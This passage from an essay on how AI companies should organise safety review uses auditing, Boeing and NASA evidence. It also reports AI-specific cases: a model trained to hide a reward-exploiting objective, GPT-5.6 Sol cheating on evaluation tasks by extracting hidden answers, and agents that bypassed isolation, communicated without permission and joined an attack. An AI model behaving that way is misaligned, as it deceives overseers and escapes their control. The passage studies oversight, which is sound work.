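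This experiment may understate the effect of a real client. The auditors only read about their employer, and nobody asked them to justify their decisions to it. They also had reasons to be on their guard, since the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice. An auditor who had worked with the same client for years might favor that client more. But when the auditors had to say what the right accounting would be, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

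In the next experiment, Moore and colleagues put 112 people in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each side. The buyer and seller negotiated over the sale of a company. The advisers gave their clients a valuation of the company, then gave the researchers a private estimate. They earned extra money if the private estimate was close to that of independent experts, who valued the company at $14 million.

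Both groups had read the same information, but the sellers' advisers privately estimated $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers estimated $9.8 million. The advisers knew their role had influenced them, but they badly underestimated how much. The sellers' advisers thought it had raised their estimates by about $0.9 million, and the buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million, which together account for only about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap.

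Some advisers got a flat fee, some shared in their client's profit and some hoped for future business. These differences in pay had no significant effect on the private estimates. In a third experiment, with another 112 people, the researchers paid every adviser a flat fee and varied how well the advisers knew their clients. Some never met their clients, while others chatted with them for a few minutes about home towns and hobbies. The advisers still favoured their clients, and getting to know them made no significant difference.

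Money and friendship may still matter. Each experiment had only 56 advisers, spread over six conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Advisers who never met their clients leaned towards them by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for the rest, but that difference could have been due to chance. A few minutes of small talk is also a poor substitute for the relationship colleagues form over two years in the same office.

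The experiments do suggest that paying Ana in cash instead of shares wouldn't make her impartial if she thought of herself as on the developers' side. The advisers had argued for their clients before they had to judge impartially. A reviewer at an AI company does something similar if she helps design a model's safeguards, defends them in planning meetings and then decides whether they are good enough. The company could prevent this by having someone else judge the safeguards, even if both people reported to the same manager. The results apply less well to a reviewer whose only job has been to judge the model.

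An AI company could run a version of this experiment on its own staff. It could take the 40 unclear answers, remove anything that identified the model, and tell half the reviewers that the answers came from their own company's model and the other half that they came from a rival's. If the first group was more lenient, the difference would show roughly how much loyalty was affecting the reviews. Running the test on both integrated and separate reviewers would show whether loyalty affected the separate ones less.

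### Loyalty to other reviewers

Some researchers argued in the 1990s that close relationships with clients made it psychologically impossible for auditors to stay objective. King (2000), in *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*, tested whether loyalty to other auditors could offset the effect of these relationships.

King put 88 students in pairs, each with a manager and an auditor, although the instructions didn't use those words. In each round, the manager chose how much of an investor's money to steal and the auditor guessed the amount. An auditor who trusted the manager did a cheap, weak audit, and might have to pay damages if it missed a theft. The auditors didn't learn what the managers had done until after about 18 rounds.

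In half of the pairs, the manager could send the auditor reassuring messages and build a good reputation in practice rounds, where stealing earned nothing. King also made half of the auditors into a group. They got to know each other while learning the rules, and they knew that at the end he would tell the whole group which auditor had the highest damages. There were eleven pairs in each of the four resulting settings.

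| Setting | Auditor chose to trust | Manager stole the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| No reassurance, no group | 42% | 46% |
| Reassurance only | 68% | 62% |
| Group only | 31% | 34% |
| Reassurance and group | 48% | 51% |

Reassurance made the auditors more trusting, and the managers took advantage by stealing more. Belonging to a group lowered trust from 68% to 48%, which was not significantly different from the original 42%. The managers gave up nothing by being honest in the practice rounds, so the auditors had little reason to be reassured by it. A reviewer in an AI company might be swayed in the same way by friendly developers who answer her questions quickly.

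Belonging to a group could also make auditors too suspicious. Auditors in a group who had heard no reassurance chose the most defensive option 49% of the time, although managers stole the maximum only 34% of the time. In AI safety review, this would mean more false alarms and unnecessary delays.

King points out that his students weren't experienced auditors and that the game had no realistic context. He also combined membership of a group with the threat of embarrassment, so the threat might explain most of the effect. In most of his tests, he treats around 200 decisions in each setting as separate pieces of evidence, although they came from only eleven auditors. He reports that the pattern was the same, but statistically weaker, when he counted each person once. The game also measured how hard auditors looked for theft, which is closer to seeing a problem than to reporting one.

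If King is right, an AI company could make Ana more independent without moving her away from the developers. She could meet every week with reviewers from other projects, who would ask how she had reached her conclusions. Those colleagues would need to care more about accuracy than about agreement, unlike the bank examiners at the New York Fed, who felt pressure from their own side to reach a consensus. The company should probably not copy King's threat to name the person with the worst record, because it would tempt reviewers to hide the problems they had missed.

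### Strong risk managers and cautious banks

Laboratory games last an hour or two, but a reviewer may work for a company for years. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied US bank holding companies, the firms that own banks, from 1995 to 2010 and built an index of how strong and independent each firm's risk management was. A firm scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was among its best-paid executives or its board's risk committee met often.

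Firms that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better performance and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. Over the whole period, firms with a higher score in one year tended to have a lower risk of extreme losses in the next. In a 2010 draft covering the 74 largest listed firms, Ellul and Yerramilli also found that those with high scores in 2006 held fewer of the privately issued mortgage securities that later caused trouble.

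This doesn't prove that the risk managers made the banks safer, because a cautious board may both hire a strong risk manager and avoid risky loans. Suppose there are 100 banks whose risk managers have no effect. Fifty are cautious, and 10% of them fail in a crisis. The other fifty are bold, and 30% of them fail. Most of the cautious banks have strong risk managers, and most of the bold ones don't.

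| Risk managers | Cautious banks | Bold banks | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40 | 10 | 4 + 3 = 7 out of 50 (14%) |
| Weak | 10 | 40 | 1 + 12 = 13 out of 50 (26%) |

The banks with strong risk managers fail about half as often, even though the risk managers did nothing.

Ellul and Yerramilli tried to deal with this by controlling for a firm's size, profitability, governance and the chief executive's pay incentives, and by comparing each firm with itself over time. The comparison over time removes the effect of a firm having always been cautious, but not the effect of a new chief executive who hires a strong risk manager and cuts risky lending in the same year. They also used a statistical method that allows for risk and risk controls influencing each other, but such methods rely on assumptions that are hard to check.

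Most of the differences that Ellul and Yerramilli studied came from the banks' own choices. A law can provide a better test because it forces bold banks to change as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used the Dodd-Frank Act, which requires bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board.

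AI companies choose their own arrangements too, so comparing them would have the same problem. If a company with a separate review unit had fewer incidents than its rivals, its founders might simply have been more careful. The bank index also combines independence with status. A chief risk officer who earns nearly as much as the chief executive may be no more candid than other risk managers, but people may listen to her more. The study therefore gives some support for making a review unit powerful, but little for merely making it separate.

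### Boeing's employees and the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers check on its behalf whether a design meets safety rules. Boeing paid its employees who did this work, but they were supposed to represent the FAA while doing it. Their position was like Ana's, except that they also had a formal duty to an outside regulator.

In 2020, the US House transportation committee published its investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which had crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The committee cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the authorised employees who answered said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

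The committee also found that some of these employees raised concerns inside Boeing but didn't pass them on to the FAA. In 2015, one of them asked whether new software that could push the plane's nose down was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing later delivered planes on which the software relied on one sensor at a time, and in both crashes the software reacted to false readings from that sensor.

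That employee mentioned the problem, but only to people building the plane. An AI reviewer can do the same by raising a worry in the developers' chat channel, where they reassure her and the conversation moves on. She may feel she has spoken up, though nobody outside the team has heard her. A company could require reviewers to send every serious concern to someone outside the development team, including those the developers think they have answered.

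Boeing later changed how it managed these employees. An expert panel ordered by Congress concluded in February 2024, after more than 250 interviews, that the new structure left fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation and made the employees' independence clearer. But it found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the rankings Boeing used to decide whom to furlough. Similarly, Ben's separate manager would protect him less than it appears on the organisation chart if the head of development helped to rank employees across the company before layoffs.

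This evidence has no comparison group. The survey recorded how people felt at a single point in time, and the panel judged a new structure without measuring whether employees reported more problems under it. The Boeing case shows that an official duty to be independent isn't enough when the company controls a reviewer's pay, but it can't show how much more candid reviewers would become under a new reporting line.

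### Appointing a critic

A company could ask one person in each launch meeting to argue against the launch, which would be cheaper than creating a new department. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), the psychologists Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared people who played this role with people who really disagreed with their group. Groups with a real dissenter came up with more and better ideas. The experiment included several versions of the devil's advocate, and none worked as well as real dissent.

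People may dismiss an objection more easily when they know someone was assigned to make it. A real dissenter risks annoying the group and may have a reason nobody else has thought of. In another experiment published that year, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. A launch team could hear the official objections, answer them and become more confident.

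These were short discussions among people with little at stake, and the researchers measured the ideas people produced, not whether a real project turned out to be safe. An appointed critic may also be better than none. Charles Schwenk reviewed earlier experiments in 1990 and found that people generally made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with an expert's recommendation alone.

Ben says what he believes, but his colleagues may treat him like a devil's advocate if they think he objects because it's his job. This would weaken the advantage of separation, since he would speak up more often than Ana but persuade people less often. He can reduce this risk by saying clearly when he thinks a model is safe, which makes his objections more informative.

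It may be more useful to find the people who already have doubts. At the launch meeting Ana attended, three of the twelve people had doubts but kept quiet. If the chair had asked everyone to write down the chance of a serious problem before anyone spoke, and had then read out the answers without names, Ana would have learned that two other people shared her concern.

One ally can make it much easier to disagree with a group. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. The participants went along with the actors about a third of the time, but much less often when one of the actors gave the right answer. They had no careers at stake, but Ana's meeting involves the same basic pressure to agree with the group.

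Ben could therefore make Ana more candid just by speaking first. The earlier calculation left this out. It showed that they would report 71% of serious problems between them if they missed problems independently. Suppose that after hearing Ben, Ana reports 75% of the problems she sees instead of 60%. She sees 80% of all serious problems, so she would report 80% × 75% = 60% of them, and the two together would report 1 − (0.40 × 0.55) = 78%.

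## How much do separate reviewers miss?

Ben's candour helps only with the problems he notices. In the invented example, he noticed 50% of the serious problems in a model and Ana noticed 80%. Nobody has measured these rates in an AI company. The closest evidence comes from accountants who have just taken on a client, NASA's attempt to make its technical experts independent, and outsiders who have examined AI models with different amounts of access.

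### New auditors

A company's new auditors are in Ben's position. They have no friends in the finance department and no earlier verdicts to defend, but they don't yet know how the business works. If knowledge matters more than distance, auditors should do worse in their early years with a client.

Deloitte Touche Tohmatsu's *Inquiry into Auditor Independence* (2002), a submission to the Australian parliament, includes a study by Marshall Geiger and K. Raghunandan that found this pattern. (Deloitte had an interest in the result, because audit firms lose clients if the law makes companies change auditors.) The study covered 117 financially stressed companies that went bankrupt between 1996 and 1998. Auditors have to warn readers if they have substantial doubt that a company will survive the coming year, but only 59 of the 117 had received such a warning in their last audit report before bankruptcy.

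Newer auditors were significantly less likely to have given the warning, even after Geiger and Raghunandan allowed for the company's size, how severe its financial trouble was, whether it had defaulted on its debts and how soon it went bankrupt. Most of the difference was in the first few years of the relationship, and after about five years, a longer relationship made little difference.

The new auditors may have missed the trouble, or they may have seen it and kept quiet. Audit firms often take on a client at a loss and earn the money back later, so a new auditor has more to lose from an early dismissal. Geiger and Raghunandan thought this could explain their result, but they conceded that auditors might instead learn more about a client over time. Only the second explanation counts against Ben, since the developers he reviews can't dismiss him. Geiger and Raghunandan also cite research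 by Zoe-Vonna Palmrose, who found that auditors were more likely to be sued over negligent work in their early years with a client, largely because they didn't know its particular risks.

The study counted missing warnings but not false ones, so an auditor who grew more pessimistic about every client over the years would score higher without getting any better at judging which clients needed a warning.

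Fraud seems to follow a similar pattern. Carcello and Nagy (2004), cited in Singer and Zhang's *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery* (2018), found more fraudulent reporting at companies whose auditors were new. But dishonest companies may change auditors more often, which would make new auditors look worse even if they were just as good. Suppose 10% of 900 honest companies and 30% of 100 dishonest ones have recently switched. New auditors then have 90 honest clients and 30 dishonest ones, so 25% of their clients are dishonest, about three times the 8% (70 out of 880) for other auditors.

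This objection is weaker for the bankruptcy study. Companies in financial trouble do change auditors more often, but Geiger and Raghunandan cite several studies in which companies that switched were no more likely to get rid of a warning than similar companies that kept their auditor.

A later test didn't reproduce their finding. In *Auditor Tenure and Going Concern Opinions for Bankrupt Clients*, Read and Yezegel (2016) examined 401 American companies that went bankrupt between 2002 and 2008. Among clients of the four biggest accounting firms, they found no significant link between how long the auditor had worked for a company and whether it failed to warn that the company might not survive. American auditing rules became much stricter in 2002, which may have made new auditors more careful.

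Singer and Zhang found that companies corrected accounting errors sooner under newer auditors. They studied 3,465 errors, some of them deliberate, and measured how long each lasted before the company corrected it. They counted an auditor's years with the client only up to the start of the error, so a long-running error couldn't have lengthened that count. Errors lasted about 9% less time under auditors with up to three years at the client than under those with four to ten, and about 6% longer under those with at least eleven.

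Singer and Zhang also used the collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002, which forced its clients to find new auditors whether or not they had anything to hide. They compared 87 former Andersen clients whose accounts already contained errors with 868 similar companies that kept their auditors. The errors lasted an average of 3.0 years at the former Andersen clients and 3.4 years at the others. The difference was smaller for companies that had probably followed their old Andersen team to its new firm, which suggests that the errors ended sooner because new people looked at the accounts.

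The study includes only errors that eventually came to light, so it leaves out any that new auditors missed and nobody found later. It also doesn't show whether the auditor, the company or a regulator found each error. Still, both findings could be true. A newcomer may miss a danger that only someone who knows the business would recognise, but be quicker to question something her predecessor had accepted for years. The same could happen at an AI company. Ben might miss the cheating that Ana heard about at lunch, but ask why everyone had stopped worrying about a test the model had been failing since March.

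### Forced changes of auditor

Some countries make companies change audit firms after a fixed number of years, so a company can't choose a convenient time to switch. Italy has required this since 1975. In the period researchers studied, an audit firm could serve three terms of three years each and then had to leave.

In one of two Italian studies that Singer and Zhang summarise, companies' profits looked more manipulated in the first three years after a forced change of auditor than later, which suggests that new auditors miss things. In the other, auditors became more cautious in their final term. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Sissons and Trombetta, 2014) gives a reason to expect this. During the first two terms an auditor wants the client to reappoint it, but in the last term it can't be reappointed. By then it also knows the client well. If the same is true of Clara,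 the outside evaluator with a desk at an AI company, her last report may be her most useful.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In South Korea, Lee found that auditors who took over under a rotation rule were more likely to give a struggling company its first warning in their first year, the opposite of what Geiger and Raghunandan's work would suggest. *Mandatory Audit Rotation*, an international comparison, found that rotation rules seemed to improve audits on average, but that quality was lower in the years immediately before and after a change of auditor. It suggests that departing auditors should leave detailed handover files and that a second person should check the work during the first year.

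Singer and Zhang judged the evidence on compulsory auditor rotation inconclusive. Research has continued, and Florio's *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* covers 128 studies published up to 2022. Part of the problem is that researchers usually have to infer audit quality from odd-looking profits or later corrections.

For AI companies, the most relevant worry may be that separate reviewers don't stay long. *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality* (2026) starts from the prediction that Italian audit partners with little time left on a client will put less effort into learning about it, since they have less time to benefit. An evaluator on a four-month project has the same incentive. She also has more to learn than an accountant does, because companies all keep ledgers in roughly the same form, while an AI company may record its training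 runs in a way that only the people who did them understand.

### NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during the launch two weeks earlier. Engineers who worried about the damage asked three times for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers never obtained any.

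The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff had sat in the meetings about the foam without challenging the analysis. It blamed this mainly on how NASA had organised them. They depended on the Shuttle programme for money and couldn't carry out detailed analyses of their own. One safety manager at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the programme and NASA headquarters at the same time. The safety staff therefore lacked both Ana's knowledge and Ben's freedom to speak.

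The board recommended a technical authority funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would control the shuttle's technical requirements, rule on every request for an exception and decide which events counted as abnormal. In response, NASA created the Independent Technical Authority. NASA's chief engineer held the authority and delegated parts of it to experts called technical warrant holders. Engineers known as trusted agents gave the warrant holders analysis and information while continuing to work on the projects.

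NASA asked a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology how it could tell whether the new authority was working. Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) describe the analysis in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*. The group identified about 250 risks of four broad kinds: the authority might approve something unsafe, forbid something safe, take too long to decide, or make a good decision that had no effect on the shuttle.

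They then built a computer simulation with equations that connected workload, skill, launch pressure, the authority's credibility and the risk of an accident. They ran it 200 times, changing their assumptions about the authority by up to 30% in either direction. In more than three quarters of the runs, the authority kept the risk low for a long time. In the others, it quickly gained influence, then lost it and didn't recover.

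Overwork played a large part in these failures. As incidents pile up, trusted agents who are already busy with project work investigate them less thoroughly. Poor investigations lead to poor fixes, which lead to more incidents. When accidents finally persuade managers to spend more on safety, the warrant holders have lost so much credibility that they can't do much with the money. The overwhelmed staff then grant many exceptions to keep the shuttle flying.

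Dulac and colleagues also found a weakness in the design. The warrant holders had their own managers and budgets, but the trusted agents were still exposed to the pressures of their projects. The warrant holders therefore relied on evidence from people who weren't independent, as Ben would if he saw only Ana's reports. Dulac and colleagues warned that warrant holders might never hear about existing problems, and suggested checking what they were working on against NASA's database of problem reports.

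NASA could look for early signs of trouble. In the simulation, the number of exceptions was a poor warning because it rose sharply only once the risk was already climbing. The number of open investigations rose sooner. Another promising sign was whether the best engineers still wanted to work for the authority, since employees tend to know which jobs matter.

This was a simulation, so it shows what follows from its assumptions rather than what happened at NASA. An earlier version predicted that independence would greatly reduce risk, but Dulac and colleagues had modeled independence by assuming better reporting, better reviews and more power for safety staff. In one successful run, the first serious accident came after about 70 years, more than twice as long as the real shuttle flew.

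NASA replaced the arrangement within about two years. Michael Griffin, who became administrator in 2005, preferred to give technical authority to the space centres' engineering organisations, which already employed most of the experts, rather than to a parallel network of warrant holders. The original arrangement didn't last long enough for anyone to judge its effect on safety. The shuttle flew only once in 2005, and NASA grounded it again after more foam came off the tank.

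Under NASA's later system, engineering, safety and medical specialists from the centres work more closely with project teams than before but have separate funding. If they disagree with a project manager, they can take the dispute up their own chain of managers, as far as the administrator. This resembles what IEEE calls the integrated form.

### What queries can't reveal

Outside testers of AI models have often had only query access, meaning they can send prompts and read the answers, much as a customer can. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, argues that rigorous audits need more than this.

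Part of the difficulty is statistical. Suppose Clara sends a model 3,000 typical customer prompts and it never gives a dangerous answer. If the true rate of dangerous answers were one in a thousand, she would still have about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of seeing none, so she can be reasonably confident only that the rate is below that. If customers send ten million prompts a day, that would still allow up to 10,000 dangerous answers a day. The estimate also doesn't cover people who try to misuse the model, because they won't send typical prompts.

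More queries would narrow the range, but Clara often can't learn from them why the model behaved as it did. If it gives no instructions for growing a virus, it may lack the information, it may have the information but refuse to give it, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. Only a lack of information would still offer protection if someone stole the model's weights.

| Clara's access | A question it helps her answer |
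|---|---|
| Queries | Does the model answer these prompts dangerously? |
| A version without filters | Did the model refuse, or did a filter block it? |
| The model's written reasoning | Did it solve the task or find a way to cheat? |
| Permission to train it further | Does it lack an ability, or is it holding back? |
| Training data | Had it already seen the test questions? |
| Records of its use inside the company | How does it behave when nobody is formally testing it? |

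None of these answers is certain. For example, a model's written reasoning may be misleading, and further training can teach it something new instead of revealing what it already knew.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested how auditors' access to a model affects what they find. They trained a model to exploit known flaws in the systems that scored its answers and to keep this objective hidden. Four teams then tried to discover the objective. The three that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed.

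One failed team is too few to show how large the effect is, and it may just have been unlucky. But the successful teams needed the data and the weights, which a company can give to a reviewer in any department. They didn't need to have worked beside the model's developers, since none of the four teams knew how the model had been trained.

### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had more than query access when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR the final model and a version without its usual safeguards, along with the model's raw written reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding tools, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

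METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But METR detected more cheating than from any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

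| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. A tester who saw only the final scores would have had to count the cheating as success, and would have got an estimate more than twenty times as high as the one from METR's standard method. METR also relied on OpenAI's other test results and the general trend in AI abilities, and judged that the model wouldn't make fully automated AI research possible.

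METR couldn't determine whether later models might learn to hide their misbehaviour. OpenAI had told it about incidents inside the company, some involving attempts to deceive people or get round restrictions. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and disclosed them. But if a future model seemed to behave much better, it might only have become better at avoiding detection. METR wrote that ordinary pre-release tests couldn't rule this out, because doing so "requires deep access to internal systems".

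The terms also limited what METR could publish. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR understood informally that the teams would check only for confidential information, and it reported making no changes to its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

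Giving evaluators access also creates practical difficulties for the company. Anthropic said that an early collaboration with METR had needed significant scientific and engineering support. Someone involved in the work later explained in an online discussion that Anthropic was rebuilding the system that ran its models while the evaluators needed a model that stayed available and answered quickly. Engineers had to keep the model running with the right access controls, and both organisations were growing so fast that the people responsible for the collaboration kept changing.

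The same person thought these difficulties were unusual. Once the system is in place, he wrote, sharing a model takes the click of a button, provided the company trusts the evaluator not to leak anything. He proposed that once ten people at a company can use a model, at least one person at METR should have access too. Another participant had heard from someone at an AI company that outside evaluators were very slow and that the company was far better at finding out what its own models could do. This account is second-hand and self-serving, but it may well have been true. Developers spend months learning how to get the best performance out of a model, and an outsider who gets poor results may conclude that the model is weaker than it is.

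Outsiders sometimes find what insiders have missed. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. So a few weeks can be enough to find new flaws when the reviewer has a narrow target and access to test it.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR had much closer access to OpenAI's internal records after the Hugging Face attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits in July and August. Wijk and Cotra worked for METR, and Greenblatt came from Redwood Research.

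OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on the same day as Wijk and colleagues' report, says that models in a security test bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and that a research model used only inside the company was mainly responsible. Wijk and colleagues, who examined the agents' behaviour from outside OpenAI, estimated that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents seemed to be trying more to understand how the test would score them than to steal its answers. The two accounts aren't completely independent, because OpenAI drew on their work for its own report.

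A few weeks earlier, METR had listed what a full investigation of this kind would need. Readers can compare that list, which The Decoder reported, with the access the investigators got.

| METR's requirement | Access in August |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | They couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had shut down and locked away; they could use GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, most with small gaps |
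| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None; the origins of the behaviour in training were outside the agreed scope |

The transcripts show how much reviewers depend on whoever selects their evidence. On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for any agent in the test that had used the main communication channel and found 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators had already seen. The first set was about 22% of what they eventually reviewed.

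They also checked for gaps by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for each one in the transcripts. They estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the channel. Ben could use the same method on any set of records. If he picks random traces of a model's actions and can't find them in the developers' files, he knows that something is missing.

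Even with the records, the investigators couldn't read everything themselves, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. They used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. It was also one of the models under investigation, accounting for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found no sign that it had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

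Wijk and colleagues learned some of what they knew from the people around them. They had assumed that a word in many of the messages referred to a stage of a project, and discovered only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained its agents to cooperate in certain situations, which might partly explain why the agents worked together so readily. Wijk and colleagues couldn't follow this up because it was outside their scope.

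OpenAI had agreed to seven questions about a period of less than three weeks. The questions excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. OpenAI had said publicly that agents had been communicating without permission since May and that they continued to compromise its systems after the period ended, but the investigators couldn't examine either activity. Forlini (2026) observed in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed some things.

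OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators said that nothing important to their conclusions had been removed except where they noted it. They also admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They said this worry had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. The three investigators therefore felt some of the pressure that Clara would feel, even though they came from other organisations and OpenAI wasn't paying them.

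### What files and conversations can replace

The investigation suggests that a company that wants to can make up for much of a reviewer's distance from the work by giving her transcripts, test results, training data and records of earlier incidents. This works best when she can search the records herself, because if she has to ask for each file, she can get only the ones she knows about.

Interviews can supply some of what nobody wrote down, such as why the developers dropped a test or what a strange abbreviation means. Open questions help. An engineer will probably say yes to "Have you followed the testing policy?", but "What surprised you in March that you've stopped thinking about?" might prompt her to describe the deleted programming tests. By May, though, she may have forgotten the incident or may think of it as a bug she fixed. Interviews also depend on particular people staying at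 the company, and OpenAI dismissed METR's technical contact for the investigation that autumn.

Ana's daily work gives her advantages that are harder to replace. She hears about problems without having to know in advance that they will matter. She also knows what is normal. If the model usually takes ten minutes on a task and one day finishes in two, she may wonder whether it has found a way to cheat, while Ben sees only a fast result. He could compare it with old logs, but only if he already suspected something. But Ana's familiarity with the model could also make her slow to notice if it gets a little worse every week.

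An AI company could measure how much Ben misses by asking him and Ana to examine the same model without talking to each other. They would give their lists in confidence to someone with no stake in the launch, so that Ana had no reason to hold anything back. Suppose she finds 40 serious problems, he finds 25, and 20 are on both lists. Ben has found half of the problems Ana found. If he also found half of all serious problems, there are about 25 ÷ 0.5 = 50 in total, and Ana has found 80% of them.

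Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, and software engineers have used the method to estimate how many faults an inspection missed. It tends to underestimate the total because both reviewers will overlook the hardest problems, so the true number will be higher than 50. But the company doesn't need the total to compare the two reviewers. Ana found 40 ÷ 25 = 1.6 times as many problems as Ben, so he has to be at least 1.6 times as candid to make up for it.

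The company could then check how Ana learned about each of the 20 problems that only she found. If she found most of them in logs that Ben couldn't open, the company should give him access to those logs. If she learned about most of them by talking with engineers, it should move his desk near theirs.

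## What separation does to reviewers' careers

In the examples so far, Ana's and Ben's abilities and candour were fixed. But the way a company organises review also affects who wants the job, how long they stay and whom they hope to work for next. Ben will notice fewer problems than he does in the examples if separation drives away good engineers, and Ana may report fewer than she does there if she hopes to become a research manager.

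### Promotion, status and shares

Suppose a company's separate review unit has eight reviewers, and its head leaves about once every six years. If one of the eight always replaces her, each has roughly a 2% chance of promotion in a given year (1 in 48). The development organisation has 400 people and fills 20 management posts a year, so a typical integrated reviewer has a 5% chance. An ambitious engineer might turn down a job in the separate unit for that reason alone.

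She might also worry about the review unit's status. If developers suspect that reviewers couldn't get jobs building models, fewer good engineers will apply to the unit, which will make the suspicion more accurate.

Ben's unit has to justify its budget too. Developers can point to the models they launched, but Ben has only the problems he found, because he can't show that he prevented an accident. If his manager counts his objections, Ben has a reason to raise twelve small ones instead of spending a month on a strange result that may turn out to mean nothing.

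Ana's promotion depends on people whose launch she may delay. Even if they don't try to punish her for a delay, they can hurt her chances by answering a promotion panel's questions truthfully, for example by saying that a colleague shipped three products while she was still running tests.

Both reviewers own shares, so both have a financial stake in the launch. In the earlier example, a delay cost a reviewer $60,000, but losing the job could cost more. AI companies usually hand over shares in instalments, and employees who leave give up the rest. If Ana is due $1.5 million over the next three years and thinks an objection carries a 5% risk of dismissal, her expected loss is $75,000, not counting her salary. Ben faces the same loss unless the company protects him from dismissal.

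Until 2024, employees who left OpenAI could also lose shares they already owned if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, refused, although his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped this condition after journalists reported on it. Later that year, Kokotajlo told Fortune that there was a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI, and that the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what employees could publish.

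### Internal audit as a step into management

Many companies have dealt with the narrow career ladder by using internal audit as a training ground. They put promising people there for a few years and then promote them into management. This attracts able recruits and teaches them how the business works, and the company gets managers who understand its controls. But an auditor who expects to join the sales division next year may not want to embarrass the people who run it.

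Outside auditors can save time by relying on the work of a company's internal auditors, if they trust it. *The Effect of Using the Internal Audit Function as a Management Training Ground on the External Auditor's Reliance Decision* (Messier, Reynolds and colleagues, 2011) found that outside auditors charged higher fees to companies that used internal audit as a training ground for managers. In an experiment, outside auditors judged internal auditors in such departments to be less objective than others, but no less competent.

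These results measure other auditors' opinions, which could be wrong. In *Rotational Internal Audit Programs and Financial Reporting Quality* (2015), Christ, Masli and colleagues looked at companies' accounts instead. Companies that rotated people through internal audit on their way to management had lower-quality financial reports than companies that didn't. The difference was smaller at companies with other safeguards, such as an effective audit committee on the board.

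Rotating auditors may have been too gentle with their future colleagues, or they may have had too little experience, since they left after a few years. The study can't fully separate the two explanations. A company should control where auditors go next if the problem is gentleness, but keep them for longer if it is inexperience. Companies also choose whether to rotate their auditors, and those that do may differ in other ways that affect their accounts.

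The results give an AI company a reason not to make review a two-year post that leads to a job in development. They are less relevant to reviewers who move to security or to a product they never reviewed.

### Reviewers who join the people they judged

Credit analysts rate how likely a company or a bundle of loans is to default. Some later work for the companies they rated or for the banks that sold the debt. Studies seem to conflict on whether the prospect of such a job makes analysts lenient.

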